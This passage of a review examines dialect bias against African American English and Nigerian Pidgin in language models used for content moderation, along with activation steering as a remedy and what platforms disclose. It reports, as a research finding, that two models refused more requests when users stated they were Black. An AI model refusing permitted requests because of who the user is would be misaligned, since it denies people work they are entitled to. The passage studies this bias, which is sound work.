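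*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) came closer, because rudeness and aggression were among the 12 traits it tested. Three models rated 2,019 AAE tweets and their standard English translations from 1 to 5 on each trait. The models gave the AAE versions worse ratings on average, and most of the gaps were small or moderate when the models saw one tweet at a time.

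The gaps generally grew when the model rated both versions together. The team measured them with Cohen's d, which here is the average difference between the two ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences. A value of 0.5 counts as medium and 0.8 as large. With DeepSeek-V3, d was above 0.5 for 8 of the 12 traits when tweets appeared alone and for 11 when they appeared in pairs. A platform that asks a model to rank a queue of reported posts might therefore treat AAE worse than one that asks about each post separately. The experiment overstates this risk somewhat, because posts in a real queue would differ in more than dialect.

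Abdullah and Orji gave ten models 260 sentences in four versions: standard American English, AAE, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. All ten linked AAE and Pidgin to more negative adjectives about tenants, neighbours and roommates. Nigerian Standard English was judged more favourably than standard American English when the question was about a tenant, but less favourably when the writer would be living closer to the person judging. Since both Nigerian varieties point to the same country, the difference between them suggests that models respond to a dialect's prestige as well as to race. The study is about housing, but it gives a reason to test moderation on Pidgin as well as AAE.

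Dialect can also make a model more lenient. Haq and Saldías asked two open models to complete sentences about race, gender, religion and politics. The models refused more often when users stated that they were Black, but almost never refused requests written in AAE. Their answers to these requests were also less sanitised, particularly on politics and religion.

This result is compatible with the older classifiers' mistakes, though it looks like the opposite, because deciding whether to answer a prompt is a different task from deciding whether a post is hateful. The dialect test also put the same AAE sentence, beginning "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", before every task, and the tasks themselves were in standard English. The model may have responded to that sentence's casual tone. Still, OpenAI's service also missed more harmful prompts in AAE, so a test of moderation should measure false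 negatives as well as false positives.

### Prompts and steering

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to be fair. Kondapally and colleagues found that such an instruction often reduced the gap in trait ratings, but the benefit depended on the exact wording and varied from run to run. A site would have to test each version of its prompt and retest whenever it changed models.

Telling models the dialect didn't reliably help either. Labelling a tweet as AAE slightly reduced the gap for two of the three models when they rated tweets separately, but labels widened it for two models when they saw both versions together. Sap and colleagues told annotators a tweet's dialect and also explained how AAE uses certain words, which a label alone doesn't do. Worked examples may help more, since they helped two of the three older models in Dorn and colleagues' test of reclaimed slurs.

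Another approach changes the model's internal calculations while it runs. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested this on six open models with 14 billion to 70 billion parameters. The researchers had another model translate 17,479 real AAE tweets into standard English and back into AAE, then asked each of the six models to label every version positive, negative or neutral.

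To avoid blaming the models for bad translations, the researchers kept only tweets for which the model gave the same label to the original and to the version translated back into AAE. Even then, the most consistent model labeled the standard English version differently for 13% of tweets, and the least consistent did so for 48%. These disagreements don't show which label was wrong, or whether the AAE version got the more negative one.

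The method they used to reduce this is called activation steering, and it has three steps:

1. They ran 7,000 pairs of tweets through the model and recorded its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Subtracting the standard English activations from the AAE ones and averaging gave a "dialect direction" for each layer.
2. They disturbed the model's input at the AAE features, restored one layer at a time, and picked the four layers whose restoration did most to make the model continue AAE text in AAE.
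3. While the model was running, they changed the activations in those four layers to h′ = h + β · w · v.

Here h is the layer's original activation and v is its dialect direction. The weight w is larger for layers that mattered more in the second step. The coefficient β sets the overall strength of the change, so the model is unchanged if β is 0.

Steering raised the share of tweets with matching labels by 4 to 14 percentage points. The share rose from 74% to 86% for Phi-4, a Microsoft model, and from 51% to 65% for Llama 3.1 70B. Retraining a small part of each model raised it by at most five points, and prompting also raised it less than steering did. General knowledge and arithmetic scores hardly changed.

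Even the best steered model gave different labels to about one tweet in seven. The study tested sentiment, not hate speech, and matching labels can both be wrong. Steering also requires access to a model's activations, so a site that sends its posts to a company's service can't use it. Such a site can change only its threshold and, if the service accepts one, its prompt.

### How platforms use these models and what they disclose

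Running a large language model on every post is often too slow and expensive. Kath and colleagues describe a typical arrangement in which a smaller, faster classifier handles most posts and passes the difficult ones to the language model. This limits how much the language model can help AAE speakers, because it never receives the harmless posts that the first classifier confidently misjudges.

Platforms can also use language models to label training data for the smaller classifiers. In one project that the survey describes, three models voted on labels for 48,330 examples of media bias, and classifiers trained on those labels did about as well as ones trained on human labels. Voting removes mistakes that only one model makes, but it wouldn't remove a tendency that most models share. Nearly all the models in the 2026 experiment with paired messages leaned the same way on AAE.

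The third use is in reviews and appeals, where a model summarises the evidence for a human moderator and drafts the explanation for the user. This may help a moderator who doesn't know AAE, but if the model misinterprets a phrase, the moderator starts from a fluent, mistaken account of why the post is abusive. Hartmann and colleagues warn that moderators already tend to trust automatic recommendations too much.

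Appeals matter more now that automated moderation looks permanent. In April 2020 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, argued that the automated systems that platforms had rushed into use during the pandemic should be temporary, transparent and easy to appeal. In July 2026 it published *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026).

Outsiders can check little of this. When Hartmann and colleagues compared the five services' documentation, only Perspective's described where the training data came from and how well the model performed. The other four services published no fairness evaluations. In its documentation for the Natural Language service, Google told customers not to rely on the scores for accuracy.

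Published accuracy figures can also lead buyers to expect far fewer mistakes than a service makes on other data. Jigsaw reported AUCs of .97 to .99 for Perspective. The audit measured .97 on comments from a dataset that Jigsaw had released, but only .70 to .83 on the other three datasets. None of these figures measures differences between dialects.

One way to get better data is through Article 40(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms to study systemic risks. Hartmann and colleagues point out that this covers Google but not Jigsaw, so it doesn't reach every company that supplies moderation tools. To measure an error gap, researchers would need random samples of both the posts a platform removed and the posts it left up, along with AAE speakers to judge them. Removed posts alone would show how often a removal was a mistake,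 but not how likely a harmless AAE post was to be removed.
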